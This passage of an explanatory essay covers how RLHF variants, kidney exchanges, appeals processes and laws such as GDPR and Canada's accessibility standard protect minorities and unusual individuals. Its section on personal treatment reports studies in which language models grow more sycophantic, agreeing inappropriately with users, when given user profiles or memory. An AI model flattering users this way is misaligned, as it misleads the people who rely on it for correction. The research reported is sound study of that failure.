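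SharedRep-RLHF splits the reward model into two parts. One part learns from everybody's comparisons which features of an answer people care about, such as length or tone. The other learns how each group weighs those features. A small group then has to supply only enough data to estimate a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted to be taught through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score:

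| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not given | not given | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Preferences known exactly | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

SharedRep did better than MaxMin-RLHF in both tasks when the minority supplied 10 per cent of the data or less. Its largest gain was on the mathematics problems at 5 per cent, where it doubled the minority's score. MaxMin-RLHF did better on those problems once the minority's share reached 15 per cent, presumably because the group then had enough data for its own reward model. Both methods scored well below what exact knowledge of the preferences would allow.

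The remedy also depends on the minority sharing something with everyone else. In both tasks, the two groups cared about one feature in common, though they weighted it differently in the film reviews. If only one rater in a thousand cares whether a screen reader can handle an answer's layout, the other 999 supply no evidence about that feature, and the shared part of the model may never learn it.

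### What a 5 per cent minority gets

Proportional designs give each group influence in line with its size. Suppose 95 per cent of people prefer answer A and 5 per cent prefer answer B, all by the same margin:

| Method | How often the model gives answer B |
|---|---|
| RLHF that always picks the highest reward | never |
| Nash learning | never |
| Random dictatorship | 5% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 5% |
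| Maximin over the two groups | 50% |

Random dictatorship means drawing one person at random and doing what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them what they want.

Random dictatorship also avoids two problems with averaging people's preferences into one model for decisions such as whom a self-driving car should protect. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer (2023) summarises research on both. Under averaging, a minority of 30 per cent gets its way less than 30 per cent of the time, and almost never if its preferences are nearly the opposite of the majority's. The majority can also cancel the minority's influence completely by misreporting its own preferences, if it is large enough and the two sides' preferences are close enough. Feffer notes, though, that under random dictatorship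 people may dislike being at the mercy of a stranger.

A developer can't run a random dictatorship on anonymous comparisons, because they don't determine how many people favour each answer. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the people in the second.

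Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore look for the best approximation. For each answer, they find the rival it does worst against and record the share of people who prefer the answer to that rival. This share is an upper limit on how many people can have the answer as their favourite, since anyone who does would choose it over the rival. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit. Suppose 50 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C; 45 per cent rank them B, A, C; and 5 per cent rank them C, A, B. The limits for A, B and C are 55, 45 and 5 per cent, which add up to 105, so the model gives C 5/105 of the time, or about 4.8 per cent.

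The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. With 20 answers, a 5 per cent minority can therefore be guaranteed at most a 0.5 per cent share. Results on real data can be better. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, every film got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share, so the favourite of a 5 per cent group would get at least 2.4 per cent of recommendations. But people preferred the recommended film to a random one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under RLHF. When the researchers trained a small language model to name a favourite colour from a list of ten, the guarantee fell to 9 per cent of a proportional share.

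A proportional share is not much protection when the minority has a lot at stake. In the Pell Grant example, a random dictatorship would give the low-income students the information they need only one time in ten. A random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the ten-person example, nine people would choose P and the tenth would choose Q, so R never wins. The tenth person would get 5 under R but can expect only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 under the lottery.

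### RLHF as a randomly drawn rater

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF is already close to a lottery of this kind. If a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its learned reward predicts, then on average it affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by copying a randomly drawn rater's choice. In the Pell Grant example, such a model would include the information 44 per cent of the time, whereas a model that always picks the answer with the highest reward would never include it.

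The proof uses the fact that training stops when the model's average choices match the raters' on every feature that the reward can use. If people's utilities are weighted sums of the same features, a model that matches these averages also matches welfare. The result also requires users to ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. It holds only on average across questions, so on a particular question the model may still favour an answer that few raters would have chosen.

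If raters all label the same mix of questions, then as their choices become less random, the procedure approaches a random dictatorship, in which one rater decides the outcome and each rater's chance of being selected equals their share of the labels. A company that collects 5 per cent of its labels from one country therefore gives that country's raters a 5 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, even if nobody intended this.

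Random dictatorship has unlimited distortion in the worst case, but its welfare loss on real preferences was moderate. When every participant was equally likely to be drawn, it lost 15.7 per cent of the best achievable welfare on choices about who should get a kidney, 26 per cent on language-model answers, 31 per cent on distributing donated food, and 41.8 per cent on trolley problems, which ask whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

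### Welfare floors

A floor protects individuals whatever their numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise Σ wₙUₙ on the condition that every person's welfare Uₙ reaches some minimum bₙ, and they show that the solution also maximises

Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ

where the extra weight ηₙ is zero for everyone who would be above the floor anyway. A planner who sets floors is therefore still maximising a weighted sum, with more weight on the people who would otherwise fall below them. In the ten-person example, the sum switches from P to R when the tenth person's weight rises from 1 to more than 2.25, and from R to Q when it passes 3. A floor of 4 has the same effect as a weight somewhere in between, but the planner doesn't have to know the right weight in advance.

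Welfare here is the gain over random answers, so a floor of zero means that nobody is worse off than they would be with random answers. Such a floor is always possible, since a model that answered at random would give everyone zero. How much the majority loses depends on how people disagree. If the only choice is between answers A and B, and 999 people want A while one wants B, the model must give B half the time, and the other 999 lose all their benefit. If there are many questions, the model can often make up for the dissenter's losses by giving their preferred answers on questions the others hardly care about.

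In data on 2,387 people's preferences between language-model answers, the utilitarian optimum left some people worse off than random answers would. So did ordinary RLHF and a random dictatorship, even though the dictatorship gave everyone an equal chance of being selected. With a floor on individual welfare, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floor rose towards zero.

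Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. Removing one of them from the dataset would make everyone else better off, which gives a developer an incentive to leave such people out. However, the estimates of how much each person reduces others' welfare are imprecise. When the researchers split each person's comparisons into two random halves and estimated these losses separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, even without floors. The floors also apply to preferences inferred from 15 features, so someone whose main concern is not among those features could be above the floor according to the estimates but badly served in practice.

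### The price of helping hard-to-match kidney patients

Kidney exchanges give better evidence of what is lost by protecting a minority, because the losses are counted in transplants rather than estimated utilities. Many people who need a kidney know someone who is willing to donate but incompatible. An exchange lets such pairs swap donors, so that Ana's brother gives a kidney to Ben and Ben's wife gives one to Ana. Organisers usually look for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

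Highly sensitised patients have immune systems that would reject most donors' tissue. A kidney exchange that only maximises the number of transplants may pass over these patients round after round, as *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) points out. They wait about three times as long as other patients, but including them can use up donors who could have helped more people.

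Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, first measured how many transplants are lost by giving these patients priority. In a theoretical model with many possible matches, the loss is at most 2/33 of transplants, or about 6 per cent. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, added donors who have no patient of their own. Such a donor can start a chain, in which each patient's partner gives to the next patient. With more than one of these donors for every eight patient-donor pairs, giving priority causes no loss of transplants in the model.

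Real exchanges have fewer possible matches, and giving highly sensitised patients priority can lose a much larger share of transplants. Suppose one unattached donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants or give to a highly sensitised patient whose partner can't donate to anyone in the pool. Strict priority for the sensitised patient produces one transplant instead of 20, a loss of 95 per cent. Priority can also lose transplants because reaching a highly sensitised patient often takes a longer cycle of swaps, which is more likely to fall through. If each transplant in a cycle has an even chance of being possible and one failure cancels them all, a two-way swap produces 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 transplants on average, while a three-way swap produces 3 × 0.125 = 0.375.

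McElfresh and Dickerson tested several rules on 314 real US kidney exchanges from 2010 to 2016. One rule gave highly sensitised patients at least a tenth of the most they could get, but the worst-case overall loss grew as planned transplants became more likely to fall through. Another rule gave these patients priority only while the overall loss stayed below 20 per cent. The loss stayed within that limit, but when most planned transplants were likely to fail, the rule sometimes matched no highly sensitised patients. In some pools of patients, an exchange cannot both guarantee something to the minority and limit the loss to everyone else.

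More options can reduce the conflict, as a ramp on the direct route would for Nadia. According to the survey of operational research, theory and simulations suggest that longer chains could include more of the highly sensitised patients without lowering anyone else's chances.

A rule that protects one disadvantaged group can harm another that is just as badly off. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) compares prioritising highly sensitised patients with prioritising patients who can't wait long, and finds a theoretical advantage in putting the time-critical patients first.

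### How one person can control maximin

Maximin ranks policies only by the welfare of the worst-off person, so someone who is very hard to help can determine the result. Suppose that under policy P, nine people have a welfare of 10 and a painful illness keeps a tenth at 1. A new policy would raise the tenth person to 1.1 but reduce each of the others to 2. Maximin chooses the new policy, even though the nine lose a total of 72 units and the tenth gains only 0.1.

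A lie can have the same effect. In the original example, suppose one of the nine people who like P best claims to get 0 from both Q and R. The lowest reported utility is now 1 under P and 0 under Q and R, so maximin picks P, the worst policy for the person maximin was supposed to protect. The Nash product also picks P. With a floor of 4, no policy qualifies, so the planner needs another rule.

Limits on what each person can demand reduce the danger. One of Wojtowicz and colleagues' floors ensures that nobody loses more than 5 per cent of the most they could gain from any model. Someone who exaggerates all their preferences tenfold gets no extra protection, because the permitted loss also grows tenfold. But someone who pretends to want the opposite of what everyone else wants could still pull the model towards answers they secretly prefer.

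They also describe a rule based on "public spirit", which requires a person to accept a loss of up to γ/(1 − γ) times the gain in average welfare, where γ is a parameter between 0 and 1. Moving from R to P lowers the tenth person's welfare by 4 and raises the average by 0.5, so the rule allows the move only if γ is at least 8/9. At γ = ½, the tenth person keeps R. In the illness example, however, if P is the starting point, the rule leaves P in place at γ = ½, because the new policy would lower average welfare and take 8 units from each of nine people.

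Using group averages also limits the effect of individual lies. In a group of 100, one person who reports 0 instead of 10 lowers the average by only 0.1. But an honest report of 0 has the same small effect, so the average also hides people whose welfare really is that low.

### People whom no group represents

Suppose a developer divides the ten people into two groups of five and applies maximin to the group averages. The tenth person's group averages (4 × 10 + 1)/5 = 8.2 under P, (4 × 9 + 5)/5 = 8.2 under R, and 8 under Q. The rule ranks Q last, although Q is best for the tenth person, and ranks P and R equally. If the developer breaks the tie by total welfare, they choose P, and the tenth person ends up with 1.

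Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, according to the reproducibility study, and developers can label only the differences they have thought of and can record. Training methods that guard against bad cases without using groups don't reliably solve this problem. One such method sometimes did worse than ordinary training in the 2025 experiments on Group DRO, although Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which also used no labels, helped speakers of a minority dialect. MaxMin-RLHF finds its own groups, but if it is set to find two, it assigns a rater who resembles no one else to the closer group, even though neither fits well.

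Group averages can also hide differences within a group. In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) note that women as a whole are harder to match because those who have given birth are more likely to be highly sensitised. An exchange that equalised the overall match rates for men and women would have to match additional highly sensitised women, which could leave highly sensitised men worse off. Zhang and colleagues instead require similar chances for men and women at the same level of sensitisation, with a relatively small loss in their simulations. But each further trait added to such a rule makes the groups smaller, until someone with a rare combination of traits, such as a deaf baker with coeliac disease, is in a group of one with almost no data.

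Individual floors don't require groups, but they protect only people whose preferences the developer knows. Wojtowicz and colleagues' test included 2,387 people and left out raters who had supplied fewer than 20 comparisons. Someone who has never rated an answer has no Uₙ in the calculation and therefore no floor, however badly the model serves them.

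## Can exceptions, appeals and personal treatment protect individuals?

An organisation can keep its objective and general rule but accommodate the people the rule fits badly. It can exempt them, let them appeal against the result, or treat people differently from the start.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a new legal right in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Under it, an organisation that uses a rule learned from data, such as a model that scores loan applicants, should not presume that the rule suits the person it is judging. It should make a decision that harms that person only if it is confident enough that they are not an exception, and more serious harm requires more confidence.

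Their argument starts from the fact that a rule can perform well on average and still fail a particular applicant. This can happen because the data contains few people like the applicant, because the model is too simple, because the setting has changed (as when a British court uses a tool trained on American cases), or because the model lacks a relevant fact. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule.

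There is a precedent in criminal law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences, because a punishment that serious requires a court to consider the offender's character, record and circumstances. Cen and Raghavan want similar care when software makes or informs a serious decision, and they ask decision-makers to consider three factors:

- Individualisation is how much relevant information the rule uses about this particular person.
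- Uncertainty is how unsure the prediction remains. More information can reduce some of it, but not the part that comes from chance or from choices the person hasn't made yet.
- Harm is how badly the decision could hurt the person.

Making a prediction more personal can leave too little evidence to support it. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records and bases each prediction on past patients who match the new one on every recorded trait. If each extra yes-or-no trait halves the number of matches, ten traits leave about 98 patients and 17 leave fewer than one. Matches run out soonest for patients with rare traits.

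Even a rule that uses everything known about a person may not be good enough. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a predicted murder. So much of the child's future is unknowable at birth that no information available then could justify confinement.

### How a decision-maker would apply it

The procedure begins with harm:

1. The organisation works out how much harm each possible decision could do to the person.
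2. If the harm could be serious, it checks what the rule takes into account about that person and how much of the training data is relevant to them.
3. It checks whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for that level of harm. If a human makes the final decision, the software has to tell them how uncertain its prediction is.
4. If the uncertainty is too high, the organisation chooses the less harmful option.

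Robodebt would have failed at the second step because a wrong debt could do serious harm, and the calculation used average pay over a year even though the benefit depended on pay in each fortnight.

The right also lets people challenge a decision afterwards, in three stages modelled on US employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the organisation neglected one of the factors. The organisation can then reply that a different decision would have taken excessive resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The person can still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those problems.

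A person claiming the right to be an exception does not have to prove that the decision was wrong. A defendant denied bail, for example, cannot prove that they would have returned for trial. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right every time, even when the sentence happened to be correct. A careful decision that turns out to be wrong need not violate it. Cen and Raghavan therefore criticise the Wisconsin ruling that let judges consider COMPAS scores, because the court accepted the tool's general accuracy as a reason to use it on a particular defendant.

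The proposal has large gaps. Cen and Raghavan don't say how to measure harm or how much uncertainty is too much. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty may also be least reliable for unusual people. And the advice to choose the less harmful option works best when only one person could be harmed. A judge who is unsure about bail can release the defendant, but that may put someone else at risk. A transplant service with one liver and two patients will harm one of them whatever it decides.

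### The UK liver appeals panel

One example of an exceptions process is the UK's National Appeals Panel, which since 2011 has considered patients who need a liver but don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. It therefore decides whether they can join the list, but not how the benefit score ranks them afterwards.

A transplant centre submits the case, and the chair checks that it is eligible. The country's other six centres each have one vote, and the patient joins the list if at least four agree. Decisions normally take up to five working days, but in the most urgent cases the centres have 12 hours to respond.

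Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals, ten of them for children. It approved 128 and declined 19, and the centres withdrew the other two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 had a transplant. Of those recipients, 98 per cent were alive after one year and 90 per cent after five.

These are excellent results, but the patients were a selected group of people outside the criteria. Their doctors had already judged their cases worth making, and the panel then turned down people with a poor outlook, including 12 with cancer. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved adults who never had a transplant, at least ten of whom became too ill for one. The adults who received transplants had a median age of 39, compared with 55 for people joining the national list, so we would expect them to live longer.

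The figures show that the standard criteria excluded some people who could benefit greatly. But each liver could have gone to someone else, so finding out whether the panel increased the total benefit would require comparing these patients with those next in line. The panel's decisions could also improve the rule itself, since several successful appeals for the same rare condition are a good reason to add it to the criteria.

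### When human review adds errors

The liver panel handled about 15 cases a year, and specialists examined each one. Reviewing every decision software makes is a different task and can make things worse.

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer catches half of its mistakes but also overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The results depend on which cases the reviewer sees:

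| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 25 | about 48 | about 73 |
| 100 appeals, 40 of them justified | 20 | 3 | 33 |

The same reviewer does harm when checking every case but does good when hearing only appeals, because mistakes make up 5 per cent of all cases but 40 per cent of appeals. This works only if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal than others. Appeals don't help someone who doesn't know that software made the decision or who can't manage the forms.

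Evidence suggests that people often overrule software badly. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate.

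This fits the liver panel's results reasonably well. Its doctors knew things about their patients that the general criteria did not cover. Michigan's fraud investigators had no extra information of this kind when they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. A reviewer needs information that the original decision did not use, as well as the power to overrule it.

### What European law requires

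The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a limited right to human review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, that law has to include suitable safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

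Limiting Article 22 to decisions made by software alone leaves a large gap. It does not normally apply if a caseworker genuinely considers the software's recommendation before deciding, even if the caseworker usually follows it. It also does not require the reviewer to be more accurate than the software. Cen and Raghavan suggest borrowing its "significant effects" test to judge harm, but the right they propose would also cover decisions people make with a machine's help.

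The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on their position on a package of amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they then had to negotiate with the other EU institutions. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest.

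### Canada's right to an alternative

Canada's 2025 standard on accessible AI goes further, at least as written. It reflects the view of its committee's chair, Jutta Treviranus, that disabled people would still be outliers in representative data because their needs vary so much.

The standard therefore asks organisations to subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions only if those people understand the decisions, consent to them and have an equivalent alternative. "Equivalent" means as available, timely, affordable and convenient as the AI. For example, Accessibility Standards Canada says a blind student whose exam software tracks eye movements must be able to choose a human supervisor without penalty.

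Some of its other requirements are:

- The organisation must employ people with enough knowledge of disabled people's needs to make the alternative decisions well.
- It must report the system's performance for disabled people separately.
- A risk assessment can't rest only on what happens to the majority, and must give priority to risks to disabled people.
- If serious or irreversible harm is possible, the organisation can't wait for precise figures before preventing it.
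- It must keep a public register of harms and contested decisions.
- It must stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria until it fixes the problem.

Treviranus's argument is strongest for people with rare combinations of needs and weaker for disabilities that many people share. If one person in 50 has a particular kind of hearing loss, a representative dataset of 100,000 people contains about 2,000 of them, which may be plenty. The right to an alternative sensibly covers both groups, so nobody has to prove how unusual they are. But separate performance figures for disabled people could still hide poor results for the rarest among them. If a system is 95 per cent accurate for 990 disabled applicants and 20 per cent accurate for another ten, its overall accuracy for disabled applicants is about 94 per cent.

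The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it. It sets out processes and intended outcomes, and leaves more precise technical guidance for later. It includes no trial evidence that the human alternative makes better decisions, and no estimate of what keeping one available would cost. A disability expert may still never have met anyone with a particular applicant's needs, but can at least ask about them.

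### Different answers for different groups

The methods described so far correct a general rule after it goes wrong. A chatbot can also give different people different answers from the start. Suppose half of its users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the reverse is true for the other half. A model that treats everyone alike can average only 0.5, but one that has data on which half each user belongs to can average 1.

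*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth, describes a way to do this when groups overlap. The developer names the groups in advance, and the program keeps a separate lottery over the possible answers for each one. When a user arrives, the program mixes the lotteries for all the user's groups, asks the user to compare two answers, and updates each of those lotteries. A comparison by a retired father can therefore improve the lotteries for older people and for parents, and the developer doesn't need a separate model for retired fathers.

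With enough data, the method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion in every named group at once. A group's distortion is lower than that, and approaches 1, when nearly all its members have the same favourite answer and the limit on how far the model may depart from its starting point allows it to give that answer.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They converted the ratings into simulated choices, trained on one choice per person, and measured the results on ratings they had held back. The six groups were everyone together and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

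| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned lotteries | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee, with no training | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without the groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the group gets about 78 per cent of the welfare it would get from its own best lottery, and 1.08 means about 93 per cent. But choosing a coffee at random gives most of that improvement. The two methods that gave everyone the same trained lottery raised average welfare above the random level but made several subgroups worse off.

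The test also limited how far any lottery could depart from equal chances, so no coffee could be chosen more than about 73 per cent of the time. The same limit applied to each group's "best" lottery, which makes random choice look better than it otherwise might. Random choice did much worse in a second test, which used an AI model's simulated ratings of six answers to a science question, partly because two of the answers were false. Its worst-group distortion was 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group-conditioned method.

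### Why a group of one gets no guarantee

The method needs data from every group. Brodkey and colleagues measure the remaining error by taking the best rival lottery for a group and subtracting the share of its members who prefer the model's answers from the share who prefer the rival's. They prove that, with high probability, this difference is at most

8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp)

Here T is the number of people in the training data and p is the group's share of the population, so Tp is the expected number of group members in the data. If the program chooses its questions adaptively, R is the number of possible answers minus one. H depends on the other settings and rises slowly as the developer adds groups or demands more confidence.

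For large groups the first term matters most, and it falls in proportion to 1/√(Tp), so halving the error takes about four times as many people. With the coffee test's settings, a million people in the data and 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

| Group's share | Members in the data | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6.7 |
| One person in a million | 1 | 280 |

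The true error can't exceed 1, because a rival can't win by more than 100 per cent. The guarantee therefore rules nothing out for the last two groups. It ruled out almost nothing in the coffee test either. With about 3,000 people to train on, the limit is about 0.85 for everyone together and above 1 for a group containing half of them. The results were good because the data were easier than the worst case.

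A better proof might produce smaller numbers, but it could not help a group of one, a person whose tastes nobody else shares. If that person has compared only two of four coffees, they have revealed nothing about the other two, and other people's choices can't fill the gap. They would have to answer many more questions or let the system learn from a long record of what they have said and done.

### Personal treatment and sycophancy

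Learning from such a record can make a model too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a particular danger for people with unusual needs or opinions. A patient with a rare condition may need a chatbot to take their account of their symptoms seriously, but also to tell them when their conclusions are wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only if the message called for correction or qualification, not if the model agreed with a true claim or respected a genuine preference. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long piece of impersonal text slightly lowered it. The profiles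 described invented people, and another AI model graded the answers, although it agreed with human graders about 92 per cent of the time.

A smaller study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US students and then tested how models responded to requests for personal advice. Adding a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect in GPT 5.1. The GPT 5.1 result suggests that a model can use personal information without becoming more sycophantic. Newer models may behave differently.

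Tailoring a model to a group has less predictable effects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used survey answers to adapt four small models to 13 US groups, such as Democrats, men and people on low incomes, then tested the models on questions that did not reveal who was asking. Sycophancy did not rise overall. In three of the four models, training on Democrats' answers made the model more likely to validate people who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, while models trained on Republicans' answers became less likely to do so. Zhao and colleagues note that a model may have absorbed a group's opinions about such disputes rather than learned to flatter people.

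Their results also show that a method can treat all groups alike and still serve them unequally. The most effective training method made the models better at matching every group's most common answers, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for all five traits the researchers used to divide people. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status.

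Dissenters within a group can lose even more, because the training data marked each group's most common answer as correct and every other answer as wrong. If a group splits 40, 35 and 25 per cent between three answers, this trains the model against the answers of 60 per cent of its members. A model adapted to a group can therefore treat that group's dissenters much as a pooled model treats a minority. People who leaned towards neither party had no political group, and those whose gender was not one of the survey's two categories had no gender group.

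### What people have to reveal

A system can't adapt to a trait without information about it. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires each user's group memberships both during training and afterwards, so a person who wants better answers has to reveal more personal information or let the system infer it.

Detailed personal records expose unusual people the most. Twenty yes-or-no traits have about a million possible combinations, enough in principle to give everyone in a large city a different profile. In practice, people with common traits share their profiles with many others. But a deaf baker who works nights and has coeliac disease may be the only person who fits that description, and removing the baker's name would not make the record anonymous.

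Accessibility Standards Canada recognises that data about disabled people is easy to trace, and requires organisations to make re-identification impossible. This requirement may conflict with its demand for a public register of harms. A register entry that explains why a system failed the baker could identify them, while an entry vague enough to protect them might not help anybody fix the problem. The human alternative has an advantage because the baker can explain their situation to one person instead of adding it to a permanent profile.

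### Decisions that people have to share

Personal treatment can't protect individuals when the same decision has to apply to everyone. A travel app can show Nadia a different map from the one it shows commuters, but it can't send one bus along two routes at the same time.

The operator may be able to share the bus over time instead. Nadia travels once a week, so it could run the detour every Tuesday. If she can choose her day, she gets the trip she needs and the commuters lose one point on one day in five. This would not work if she had a hospital appointment that fell on a different day each week, and a liver can't be shared over time.

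### Lotteries when everyone uses the same model

If every employer uses the same decision-making software, Cen and Raghavan point out, the same person may be overlooked repeatedly. When employers decide separately, an applicant whom one misjudges may still impress the next. Ten employers who each had an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting someone would all do so only about six times in a million. If they all relied on one score with the same error rate, they would all do so 30 per cent of the time.

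Making the decision partly random can break this pattern. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue for lotteries when a model allocates something scarce, partly because a fixed ranking ignores how uncertain the model's predictions are.

Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, each of which can interview 20 of them. Each employer could interview the top ten and draw the other ten at random from those ranked 11 to 50, instead of taking the top 20.

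| Rank | Interviews without a lottery | Average interviews with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 21–50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 51–100 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone in the middle group now has about a 94 per cent chance of at least one interview. Employers lose something by interviewing lower-ranked applicants if the ranking is accurate, but very little if it barely distinguishes the 15th applicant from the 35th. Each employer has to hold its own draw, because if the software company drew one list for all of them, the same people would miss out everywhere.

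A lottery suits interviews better than punishments. Nobody should go to prison because of a coin toss, and accusing welfare claimants at random would only distribute the false accusations differently. A lottery also does nothing for an applicant whom the model wrongly ranks 90th, perhaps because their career is unusual. Each employer could instead reserve one of its 20 interviews for a draw among the bottom 50, which would give each of them about an 18 per cent chance of at least one interview. The applicant with the unusual career would probably do better if they could explain it to a person before the ranking.
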